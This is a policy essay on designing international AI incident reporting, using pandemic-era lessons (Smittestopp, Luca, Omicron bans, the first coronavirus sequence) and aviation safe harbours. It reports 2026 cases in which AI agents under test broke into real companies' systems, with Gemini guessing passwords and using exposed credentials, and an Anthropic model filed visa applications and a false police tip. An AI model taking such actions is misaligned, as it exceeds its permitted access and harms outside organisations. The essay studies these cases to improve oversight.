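Norway's contact tracing app, Smittestopp, collected continuous GPS location as well as Bluetooth contacts. In June 2020 the country's data protection authority gave notice of a temporary ban, and the health institute stopped collection and deleted the data. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), the regulator objected that only about 14% of people over 15 used the app, that infections were low and that nobody had shown a need for GPS. Users also could not agree to contact tracing without agreeing to research use. The app collected data from every user, although alerts were running in only three test municipalities.

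The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed. It warned in *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020) that Norway would be less prepared for new outbreaks, and noted that early data had already shown people moving closer together from around 10 May. This was useful, but it came from the second purpose, which users could not refuse. The Norwegian parliament required the next version to separate the purposes. An AI reporting form could have the same fault if developers had to accept research, enforcement and intelligence use before sending a warning.

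German officials broke a clear law when they used data from Luca, an app for checking in at restaurants and events. Luca encrypted visitors' details, and only health offices could use them, to trace infections. After a man's fatal fall in Mainz in November 2021, police and prosecutors persuaded the local health office to release the data and contacted 21 potential witnesses, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Police in Western Australia acted lawfully when they used check-in data to investigate two serious crimes. They refused the government's request to stop, so the state had to pass a law to stop them, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. The state's auditor later found that police had accessed the data three times.

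The police could not have done this with a decentralised server, because it held nothing that identified a witness. In Singapore, an existing statute overrode the promise to limit use of the data, and in Mainz an official cooperated with the police despite a law against it. For AI reports, the safest protection against misuse of a field is to leave it out.

### What uptake bought, and the square rule

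The app for England and Wales, which used the Apple–Google system, shows how much a strictly limited design could still achieve. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months, from late September to December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used the app regularly. It sent 1.7 million alerts, and about 6% of those alerted later tested positive, close to the rate for contacts traced by hand.

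The app can record a contact only if both people have it. If users mix at random with everyone else, the share of contacts covered is the square of uptake, so 28% uptake covers about 8% of contacts.

| App | Uptake | Contacts with both people covered |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, June 2020 | 14% of people over 15 | 2% |
| England and Wales, late 2020 | 28% | 8% |
| Singapore, January 2021 | 78%, app or token | 61% |

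Users also had to agree to alert their contacts after a positive test, and 72% did, which lowers the figure for England and Wales to about 6%.

The measured effect was larger than that. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases, based on the number of alerts and the infection rate among those alerted, or 594,000, based on a comparison of neighbouring areas with different uptake. About 1.9 million cases occurred, so the reduction was 13% or 24%. Part of the gap arises because preventing an infection early also prevents those it would have led to. App users may also have mixed with one another more than they would by chance.

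The study is observational, and areas with high uptake may also have been more careful in other ways, which would make the higher estimate too high. But a natural experiment suggests the effect is real. In late October 2020 an update made the app send 2.9 times as many alerts per case, and the estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, according to Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimate that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

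The same square rule applies to a pool of AI incident reports when the aim is to link events at different companies. If an attacker uses two developers' models and the pool's members account for half of all incidents, the pool will hold reports from both developers only a quarter of the time. If the attacker uses three companies' models, the pool will hold all three reports an eighth of the time.

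Stricter limits on use may persuade more developers to join. If they raise membership from 50% to 70% (illustrative figures), the share of linked pairs that the pool covers rises from 25% to 49%, because it covers a pair only when both developers are members. The stricter pool is then more useful unless its limits remove more than about half the value of each match.

Developers won't join at random, however. If every American developer joined and no Chinese one did, the pool would cover all patterns among American companies and none that involved both American and Chinese companies. Warnings also need not follow the square rule. A pool with half of all developers and half of all potential victims covers a quarter of cases if only members may receive warnings, but half if anyone may. That is a reason to send warnings to non-members and restrict only the detailed files.

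### How the EU connected its apps

Contact-tracing apps stopped working at borders because a German phone had no access to the keys of an infected Italian. *European Proximity Tracing* (2020), by the eHealth Network of national digital health authorities, proposed that each country's server send the keys of its infected users to a shared gateway, which would hold them briefly and offer them to every other country. Phones would still do the matching. No names or contact lists would cross a border, and each country would keep its own app.

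The gateway opened in October 2020 with three countries connected. Twenty apps were compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *EU contact tracing app interoperability gateway goes live*, but each needed tests and an update first. France and Hungary could not join because their systems were not decentralised and did not produce keys that another country's phones could match. Switzerland had a suitable app but is outside the EU and the European Economic Area. According to a document released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, the European Commission could not extend the gateway's rules to such a country without an agreement, and even these random identifiers counted as health data.

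A similar exchange could work for AI incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim could have sent every developer the times of the intrusion and the network addresses it came from. Each developer would have searched its own logs and replied only if it found a match. No developer would have had to give its logs to a rival or a foreign government.

Unlike a phone, a developer has a reason to hide a match, so the exchange should record each query and each reply, including "no match". A developer later caught denying a match would then have a false statement on record, which increases the penalty for concealment. Parties also need to agree on the data format and the legal basis for the exchange before an incident. The French and Swiss cases show that a country can fail on either one.

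### The case for wider use

Strict limits on data use can hinder both police and researchers. In the February 2021 debate, Balakrishnan asked members whether they would refuse to let police unlock a kidnapped child's tracing token. Police can already obtain bank and phone records in such cases, so an absolute ban on police use of contact data would be hard to defend. Kendall and colleagues wrote that the app's anonymous, minimal data limited their analysis, and they had little information on whether people followed the alerts.

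The strongest argument against limiting the use of AI incident data is that a badly written limit could give a company an excuse to stay silent about a danger to life, as OpenAI allegedly did in the case of the Canadian school shooting. Regulators also need to use incident reports to improve their rules, and intelligence services are often best placed to tell an AI accident from a foreign attack.

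Most of these needs do not require open access to the shared copy. TraceTogether's records existed only on users' devices and, after an upload, on the health ministry's system. A developer's original logs, by contrast, stay with the developer, where a court in its own country can order their release and foreign prosecutors can request them through existing legal-assistance treaties. Limiting use of the shared copy therefore stops agencies from using the incident channel to avoid asking a court, without making anyone immune.

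Singapore's February law is a good model for the exceptions because its list is short and closed. An AI arrangement could permit use of the data outside its purpose only to prevent imminent death or serious injury, or to investigate a few named crimes by a model's users. The safe harbour should cover what regulators may do to the company that reports.

Intelligence services are the hardest to restrict, because they can use a description of a flaw without anyone noticing. No clause can reliably prevent this, so the sender should assume that intelligence services will read whatever it sends abroad. That assumption matters most for the US–China channel, which has no published rules on how data may be used.

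### Which fields cross the border

| Part of the report | Does it cross the border? | Who may use it | How long the recipient keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, type of system, target, whether it is still active | Yes, in the first warning | Anyone who needs to defend a system | No limit |
| Network addresses and similar traces | Yes | Duty offices, victims and developers, to search their own logs | 90 days after the case closes |
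| Records taken from a victim | Only back to the victim's country | The victim and its data protection authority | As that country's law allows |
| User conversations | No, only a summary without identities | Courts and regulators in the developer's country | Not applicable |
| Analysis of the cause | Yes, without trade secrets | Registered specialists | One year, then public unless the danger persists |
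| Working attack or unpatched flaw | Only to whoever must fix it | The maker of the affected system | Until the fix is in place |

The third row is an exception to the preference for sending less data. If an agent has copied patients' records, only the victim's country can warn those patients, so it needs to know who they are.

The retention periods used in the pandemic are too short for AI incidents. TraceTogether kept data for 25 days and France's app for 14, which suited a disease whose symptoms appear within about two weeks. AI incidents can take months to surface, as the Medicare breach and the visa applications by Anthropic's model did. The developer should therefore keep its original logs for at least a year, and longer once anyone has asked about an incident. The recipient can delete its copy much sooner.

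Limits that are too strict make reports omit so much that recipients have to ask for the same missing facts each time. When limits are too loose, developers start giving the important details by telephone, or their written reports include only what the press already knows. Luca's developers said they often received police requests and routinely refused them. Whoever holds AI incident data should publish a count of such requests, including refused ones, because a rising count would show pressure on the limits before anyone breaks them.

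## Protect those who report from punishment

Limits on the use of data protect the people named in a report and, to some extent, the sender's secrets, but they do not stop other governments from acting against the sender once they know what happened. South Africa won praise for quickly reporting the Omicron variant in November 2021, yet faced travel bans within days.

### Omicron, day by day

In early November 2021, South Africa was recording only 100 to 200 new COVID-19 cases a day. Around the middle of the month, cases began to climb around Pretoria, and a common test started to miss one of the virus's genes, a sign of an unusual variant. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) gives the laboratory dates, and the other dates come from official statements.

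- *11 November:* Health workers in Gaborone, Botswana's capital, took four samples linked to foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. A laboratory sequenced them on 17 and 18 November.
- *19 November:* A South African team found a new lineage in all eight of the odd samples it sequenced. It then found the same lineage in 29 of 32 routine samples from Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria.
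- *22–23 November:* Botswana's scientists told their health ministry, and the next day uploaded the sequences to GISAID.
- *24 November:* South Africa reported the variant to the WHO.
- *25 November:* South Africa's national institute for communicable diseases told the public.
- *26 November:* WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) named it a variant of concern.
- *27 November:* South Africa's government protested against travel restrictions that several countries had already announced.
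- *28 November:* By the count in travel advice from the WHO (2021), 56 countries had travel measures meant to keep the variant out.

South Africa reported to the WHO five days after its first results, and the WHO still commended its speed. A good laboratory needed those days to establish that it had found something new and widespread, so rules that reward "prompt" reports should allow time for such checks.

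South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Its statement, *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021), added that other countries had found cases with no recent link to southern Africa and had met a very different reaction. According to the African Union, laboratories in 37 countries had logged 635 Omicron cases by early December, including 228 in South Africa and 143 in the United Kingdom, yet most border closures applied only to South Africa and its neighbours.

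Governments that closed their borders had some reason to single out Gauteng. The share of positive tests there rose from under 1% to 35% in four weeks, and no other known outbreak was growing as fast. They had much less reason to ban flights from neighbouring countries. The WHO's African office noted that only two of the southern African countries under flight bans had found the variant.

Estimates of the cost are partial. South African tourism businesses surveyed at the time reported roughly 1 billion rand (about $60 million) in cancelled bookings in the first two days. That figure omits later losses and includes some cancellations that would have happened without a ban. For comparison, *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note from Geneva's Graduate Institute, puts Mexico's tourism losses from the 2009 flu pandemic at $2.8 billion, including losses caused by travellers' own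 fears.

The bans also hurt the work that had produced the warning. According to the African Union, they made it harder for scientists in the region to get the reagents they needed to track and study Omicron. A country could therefore share less after a ban even if it was just as willing to share as before.

### Whether penalties delay later reports

The WHO and the African Union both warned that the bans would discourage countries from sharing data, but neither offered any measurements. The best evidence for this predates COVID-19. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) coded how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that delays occurred because states were unwilling to report, as well as because they were unable to. The meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues also suggests that penalties discourage reporting, though its evidence on penalties was weaker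 than its evidence on aid.

Much of the failure to report still comes from inability. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a study of field epidemiologists, found political and economic barriers, but also too few staff, poor diagnostics and slow logistics. Protection from punishment doesn't help a ministry that can't detect an outbreak. Nor would it help a small company that misses AI incidents because no one reads its agents' logs.

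Sharing did not visibly fall in the first weeks after the Omicron travel bans. Viana and colleagues found 248 Omicron genomes from southern Africa on GISAID on 7 December. By 11 December they could analyse 553 of the region's genomes from the variant's main branch alone. Laboratories in the region kept uploading genomes at a growing rate while the bans were in force, so the warnings that bans would discourage sharing remain a prediction.

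These numbers are a weak test of that prediction, because South Africa had already been punished and would have gained nothing by going silent. A stronger test is whether a health ministry that watched the episode waits a week longer to report its own unusual variant, but a late report is hard to tell from a late discovery. South Africa also had little to gain by waiting in November. Botswana's sequences were public on 23 November and Hong Kong had found the variant in a traveller from South Africa, so the chance of discovery, *p* in the reporting inequality, was close to one. A country that finds a variant alone has much more reason to wait.

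### How much time the bans bought

Governments that imposed bans replied that even a short delay let them prepare. The epidemic's growth rate gives a rough upper limit on that delay. If a ban stops nine in ten infected travellers, infected arrivals return to their earlier level once the epidemic at the source has grown tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. One of Viana and colleagues' estimates put Omicron's doubling time in South Africa and Botswana at 3.9 days, so the delay would be about 13 days. If a ban stops half of infected travellers, the delay is one doubling, or about four days.

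The real gain was probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that the virus can arrive only from the banned countries. Viana and colleagues date the common ancestor of the sequenced Omicron viruses to about 9 October, nearly seven weeks before the bans, and 87 countries had found the variant by 16 December. Research on earlier restrictions found delays in the same range. Chinazzi and colleagues modelled the January 2020 closure of Wuhan in *Science* and found that it slowed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, although it cut cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% for some weeks. Massive Science, a popular science site, also describes the delay from restrictions as a few weeks at most.

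Two weeks can still help a country with vaccine in stock, which can give many booster doses in that time, though a country without vaccine gains little. A total ban on precautions is therefore hard to defend and harder to enforce. The International Health Regulations (IHR) already require states to justify significant travel restrictions to the WHO, but according to Think Global Health, this requirement has done little to stop states from imposing them.

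A narrower rule has a better chance. It would let governments restrict whatever carries the risk, but they would have to apply the same restriction wherever the risk appears, regardless of who reported it. Each restriction would end after a fixed period unless the government published a reason to renew it. Under such a rule in 2021, flights from Johannesburg might still have stopped for two weeks, but flights from countries with no known case would have continued, as would shipments of reagents.

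A developer that reports an AI incident could face something close to a travel ban. A foreign government could block its models, drop them from public contracts or cut off a shared research project. If another company's model has the same flaw and stays on sale because nobody has reported it, the first company has been punished for reporting.

### Europe and California after the Hugging Face incident

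OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and the office later questioned the company about it. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questioning as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

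The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into the case by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The outcome is uncertain partly because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

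California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. The state sued even though its emergency office believes OpenAI had no duty to report the hack to California.

Neither case is clearly a punishment for reporting. To tell whether a consequence was imposed for the report or for something else, a drafter can ask whether it would have followed if someone else had reported the incident.

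| Ground for the consequence | Would it follow if an outsider had revealed the event? | Example | What a safe harbour should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report itself | No | Flight bans on countries that shared data, while others with cases stayed open | Forbid it |
| The harm, or the failure behind it | Yes | California's lawsuit; the AI Office's questions about containment | Reduce official penalties, keep compensation |
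| A late or thin report | Only if a duty to report existed | The AI Office's view that the first documents were insufficient | Leave it in place |
| Concealment | Yes, and it should be heavier | Denying a match that the company's logs show | Increase it |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI identified itself as the source, so the questions about containment and the lawsuit would probably have followed without any report from OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers may still conclude that disclosure invites scrutiny. The AI Office's requests cover two incidents, both of which the companies had disclosed themselves. Euractiv found that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and no penalty for it is publicly known. The facts of that incident are less certain, which may explain the difference, but other companies still see a disclosed incident under scrutiny and an unreported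 one left alone.

The German website incident of May illustrates the third row of the table. OpenAI filed a report on it, bringing the number of incidents it formally reported to two of the three. The Commission said on 7 September that it was looking into the matter, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had found the breakout. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, insisted that such reports be precise about remedies. A regulator is right to demand precision, but if it treats a sparse first notice as a breach, companies will wait until they can write a complete one. The staged deadlines in the European code help because only the later reports have to explain the cause.

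### Protections a draft can offer

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that a report is no admission of guilt | Treating the act of reporting as a confession | Use of the contents as leads or evidence | EU reporting template |
| Confidentiality | Loss of customers, copying by attackers | Penalties from the recipient itself; leaks | SB 53's exemption from California's public records law |
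| Delayed publication | Attacks before a fix, sudden market reaction | Every penalty once the delay ends | Withheld details of the cryptographic weaknesses |
| Ban on using the report | Fines and lawsuits built on the report | The same facts from other sources | US cyber reporting law of 2022 |
| Immunity for prompt reports | Penalties for the underlying violation | Victims' claims, if the draft says so | US aviation programmes |

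The European protection is the weakest of the five. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's template does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as European data protection law does not for a data breach notice, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. That does not prevent the AI Office from opening a case based on the report's contents. The office says it prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This helps a company that trusts the current officials, but their successors can drop the preference.

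Confidentiality and delay work only while the event is secret. They would not have helped South Africa, because the sequences were already on a shared database when the country reported. They suit incidents that outsiders cannot see, such as a stolen model or an agent that escaped and left no trace. Companies also find these incidents easiest to hide.

The American cyber reporting law goes further. Government agencies may not use information obtained solely through a report to regulate or punish the company that sent it, and courts may not admit the report, or drafts prepared for it, as evidence. This addresses companies' worry that a careful analysis of causes will be used against them in court. Victims can still get the facts, because the company's own logs remain available to the courts. Nobody has tested these protections yet, because the reporting rules are unfinished.

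### Negligence, and the limits aviation sets

Protecting companies that report incidents could make them careless if it reduces their losses so much that prevention no longer saves them money. Suppose, for illustration, that better containment costs a developer 5 and cuts its yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If an incident costs the developer 100, containment saves 10 on average and is worth buying. If a safe harbour for reporting reduces that loss to 40, containment saves only 4, and the developer does better to skip it and report any incident that happens.

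The table combines this with the starting case of the reporting inequality, where aid is worth 20 and a party caught staying silent loses 150.

| Protection for prompt reporters | Developer's loss after reporting | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is at least | Average saving from containment, which costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.53 | 10 |
| Official fines waived | 70 | 0.33 | 7 |
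| Fines and most claims waived | 40 | 0.13 | 4 |

The middle row makes reporting more attractive while keeping the incentive to be careful. The numbers are illustrative, and with real ones there might be no option that does both. Still, the example supports a general preference for waiving official fines while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

Aviation reached a similar position through practice. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it records the violation but imposes no penalty, provided that:

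- the pilot sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA had found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

Airlines have a separate programme, which is the closer model for a frontier developer. An airline avoids a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency learns of it by other means, stops the violation immediately and agrees a lasting fix.

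In 2007, Southwest Airlines used the airline programme to disclose that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for more than a week, on about 1,450 flights. The case became public because FAA inspectors went to Congress. The agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and the airline settled for $7.5 million. The programme's written conditions were sound, but they failed because the official who applied them was too close to the airline. A national AI agency that depends on a handful of developers for its expertise could easily become too close to them as well.

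For AI incidents, a drafter could adapt the aviation conditions as follows:

- *Who qualifies:* a party that sends its first notice within the deadline and before the recipient has asked it about the event. The airline rule would be too strict here, because a victim often announces an intrusion before anybody knows whose agent it was.
- *What it covers:* official fines for the underlying failure, and any use of the report or its analysis as evidence against the sender.
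- *What it leaves out:* victims' claims, deliberate acts, false statements, an agent that the developer left running after it knew, and the same fault a second time within five years.
- *Who decides:* a panel that does not handle the developer's licences or contracts, and publishes each decision with a short reason.

OpenAI would probably have met the first condition for the Hugging Face incident. California could still have sued over the safeguards. It could have used public statements and whatever its own lawyers obtained as evidence, but not the report.

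When a clause protecting those who report is too weak, the first notices come from law firms hours before the deadline, and no analysis of causes follows. When the clause is too generous, one company reports the same fault repeatedly, or many reports arrive just after journalists start asking questions.

No recipient can promise protection from another jurisdiction's courts. If Singapore hosted a reporting scheme, it could guarantee that its own agencies would not use a report against its sender, but it could not bind California's attorney general or a private claimant in Germany. Each participating country would have to write the ban on use into its own law. In the United States that would mean federal legislation, because an agreement between officials would not stop individual states from suing. The US–China channel is too urgent to delay until such laws pass. Its drafters can realistically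 obtain at most a political promise that neither government will impose new trade restrictions because of a notice it receives, at least while the sender is still answering questions.

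## Make sure incidents come out by other routes

Some parties will stay silent even with a safe harbour, because they expect nobody to find out. Other countries then depend on a victim, journalist, outside evaluator or employee to report the incident. In January 2020, one laboratory and a colleague abroad made the first coronavirus sequence public, after Chinese state laboratories had held it for more than a week.

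### How the first sequence got out

In *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), published by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press (AP) reconstructed those weeks from internal documents, interviews and recordings of WHO meetings. Its laboratory dates largely match those in *COVID-19* (2021), for which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed internal WHO correspondence and interviewed people involved in China.

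| Date | What happened | What other countries had |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 December 2019 | Wuhan doctors send samples to private laboratories; one company finds a SARS-like virus and tells city officials | Nothing official |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia | Nothing official |
| 31 December | A Chinese business news site reports on a notice; Taiwan's disease agency and the outbreak-monitoring site ProMED pick it up | News of an outbreak |
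| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has almost the whole genome | No sequence |
| Early January | China's National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish on the virus without permission | No sequence |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai and two more state laboratories have the genome; the WHO alerts all governments to the outbreak | An official warning, no sequence |
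| 11 January | Edward Holmes posts Zhang's sequence online | The sequence |
| 12 January | Three state laboratories publish theirs; Shanghai officials order Zhang's laboratory to close | More sequences |
| 13 January | The WHO publishes a test protocol; Thailand confirms the first case outside China | A way to test |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people | Confirmation of the main danger |

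Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, learned of the outbreak from ProMED on New Year's Eve and contacted Zhang, a colleague. According to Holmes (2021), in *The discovery, origins and evolution of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)*, Zhang's laboratory received seven samples on 3 January, had the genome 40 hours later and warned the health ministry the same day that people should take precautions. AusDoc's *Professor Eddie Holmes* reports that six days of silence followed. On 11 January, Holmes phoned Zhang, who was boarding a flight to Beijing, and got permission to publish the genome. Holmes posted the file 52 minutes after receiving it, according to Powell, in *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*. The posting, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, is dated 10 January, the date some timelines use.

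The next day, Shanghai's health commission ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reported that officials gave no reason, that the laboratory had passed its annual inspection a week earlier and that any link to the release was unclear. Officials had reportedly also ordered a temporary closure on 6 January, before the release, so the second order may not have been simply a punishment for it. Other scientists could still conclude that releasing data risked punishment. Wuhan police had already reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*.

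China's government denies that it delayed sharing information. In the official timeline, given in China Daily's *10 key phrases in China's fight against COVID-19* (2020), China reported regularly to the WHO from 3 January, identified the virus on 9 January and released its sequence on 12 January. When the AP published its findings, a foreign ministry spokesman called them totally untrue, according to KFF's *China rejects report that it delayed COVID-19 information sharing with WHO* (2020). China's National Health Commission (2025) repeated five years later that the country had been "open and transparent". In an early notice included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, the WHO also credited China with sharing the sequence on 12 January.

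The official dates are mostly accurate, but they leave out the genomes that state laboratories held from 2 January and Zhang's release one day before the official one. National Health Commission officials later said the publication ban was meant to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to let four state laboratories reach consistent results. The first reason can justify controls on samples, but a sequence cannot infect anyone. The second reason is stronger, since Holmes recalls that the first company to sequence the virus mistook it for SARS, and the news caused an uproar on Chinese social media. But four laboratories had the genome by 5 January, so officials could have compared the results then.

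### What the duty to notify achieved

China was legally required to report the outbreak to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. The panel found that the WHO instead learned of it on 31 December from an enquiry by Taiwan, the ProMED alert and a public bulletin that its Beijing office noticed. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases on 3 January, two days after the WHO first enquired but on the same day that it formally requested verification.

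The duty therefore got the WHO an official confirmation and a case count, which let it alert every government on 5 January. It did not produce the virus's sequence, and the WHO waited at least two more weeks after 11 January for detailed patient data. In the recordings the AP obtained, WHO officials complained that China was stalling while technically meeting its obligations. One said China gave them information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), concluded that some of the information requirements were "too vague".

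The WHO could not compel anyone to share more, so it praised China in public, probably to coax out more details, as the AP concluded. Governments that relied on those statements got a rosier picture than WHO staff had. Any body that receives AI incident reports from a handful of developers will face the same pressure to be polite. It needs sources that the developers don't control, so it can risk offending them.

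The AP's figures give a rough idea of how much the outbreak grew during the silence. Chinese data compiled later show that it grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. At that rate, it grew by a factor of four to six in the nine days between a state laboratory first sequencing the genome and Holmes posting it. Releasing the sequence earlier would not have prevented all of that growth, because most governments did little even in February. But testing would have started sooner. The WHO had a testing protocol two days after the release, and Thai scientists who had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had lacked a Chinese sequence to compare it with.

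Journalists and monitoring sites revealed the outbreak within a day of the internal notices, but they could not reveal the genome. That required someone with a copy, a trusted colleague abroad and a website outside Chinese control. Once one copy was public, the state laboratories gained nothing by withholding theirs, and all three published within a day. A drafter therefore needs only a safe way for one insider to speak.

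### Google's Gemini and a newspaper's question

AI developers' disclosures also followed one another in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its tests and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urged other developers to do the same. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident.

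Google confirmed only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies in May. The break-ins happened during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the exercise asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the delay before Google's confirmation at nearly two months.

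Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company called them a case of mistaken identity in which the model had acted appropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting.

This defence has some merit, because the model stopped, Google's security team contacted the affected companies, and no US federal law clearly required a public report. But a company whose server an agent has entered doesn't much care about the agent's motives. Irregular also said that the same fault in its tests had led to incidents at other developers, and a foreign government that uses outside testers would have wanted to know that in July. A reporting rule triggered by unauthorised entry would have covered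 all three break-ins, whatever the model intended.

Reporters can ask only about what someone has told them or left in public view. They also concentrate on a few large American companies and can work more freely in the United States than in China, so Beijing will learn more from the press about American incidents than Washington will about Chinese ones. American negotiators may reasonably ask for stronger verification in return, and Chinese negotiators may see little reason to agree.

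### Twenty visa applications nobody questioned

The State Department learned from Anthropic that the company's model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted one in May and nineteen in August. The department had not processed any of them and said its systems were never compromised.

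An incomplete form from an AI agent looks much like one from a person. The agent had not hacked anything, so there was no intrusion to detect. If someone had recognised that the May application came from an AI agent, Anthropic could have fixed the test before August. The Philadelphia police also learned from Anthropic that their July tip was false. In cases like these, the developer may be the only one able to find the incident, by reading its own logs.

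*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how Anthropic's reports led the White House to tell all developers to disclose incidents immediately. That is better for Anthropic than a penalty, because its competitors now face the same demand.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could read logs that victims and reporters never see. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes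 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Having to prepare material for an outsider has already exposed one incident. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of test records, which the company found in August while compiling material for METR. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Readers outside the company see much less than the evaluators do. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report drew on examples missing from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its conclusion and say that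 evidence was missing, which is useful, but a ministry in Jakarta or Canberra would have to take that conclusion on trust.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR works by agreement with the company it examines. The authorities that supervise an international bank also share findings across borders through standing groups called supervisory colleges. None of the embedded evaluators answers to a foreign government, and the published terms do not require them to warn a victim abroad.

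A government's own testers are not necessarily better placed. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The story came out a day before Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR, and five weeks after the institute had reported an incident with an earlier Claude model. The case shows that a developer can end a foreign government's access when it chooses, though the timing does not show that the institute's incident report was the reason.

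An international arrangement could improve these contracts with three additions:

- An evaluator that finds an intrusion abroad may warn the affected country's duty office if the developer has not done so within 72 hours, without describing the method.
- Each published report states how many passages the company removed and why.
- An official from a participating government other than the developer's may read the removed passages on the premises.

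Developers will probably accept the second most easily. The third would be hardest for Washington, which may treat the contents as secret.

### Raising the chance of discovery across borders

Even if each route is unlikely to reveal an incident, several together can make hiding one risky. If the routes work independently, an incident stays hidden only when all of them fail, so the chance of discovery is one minus the product of their chances of failing. The figures below are illustrative.

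| Route | Chance of revealing an incident now | Chance with the measure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
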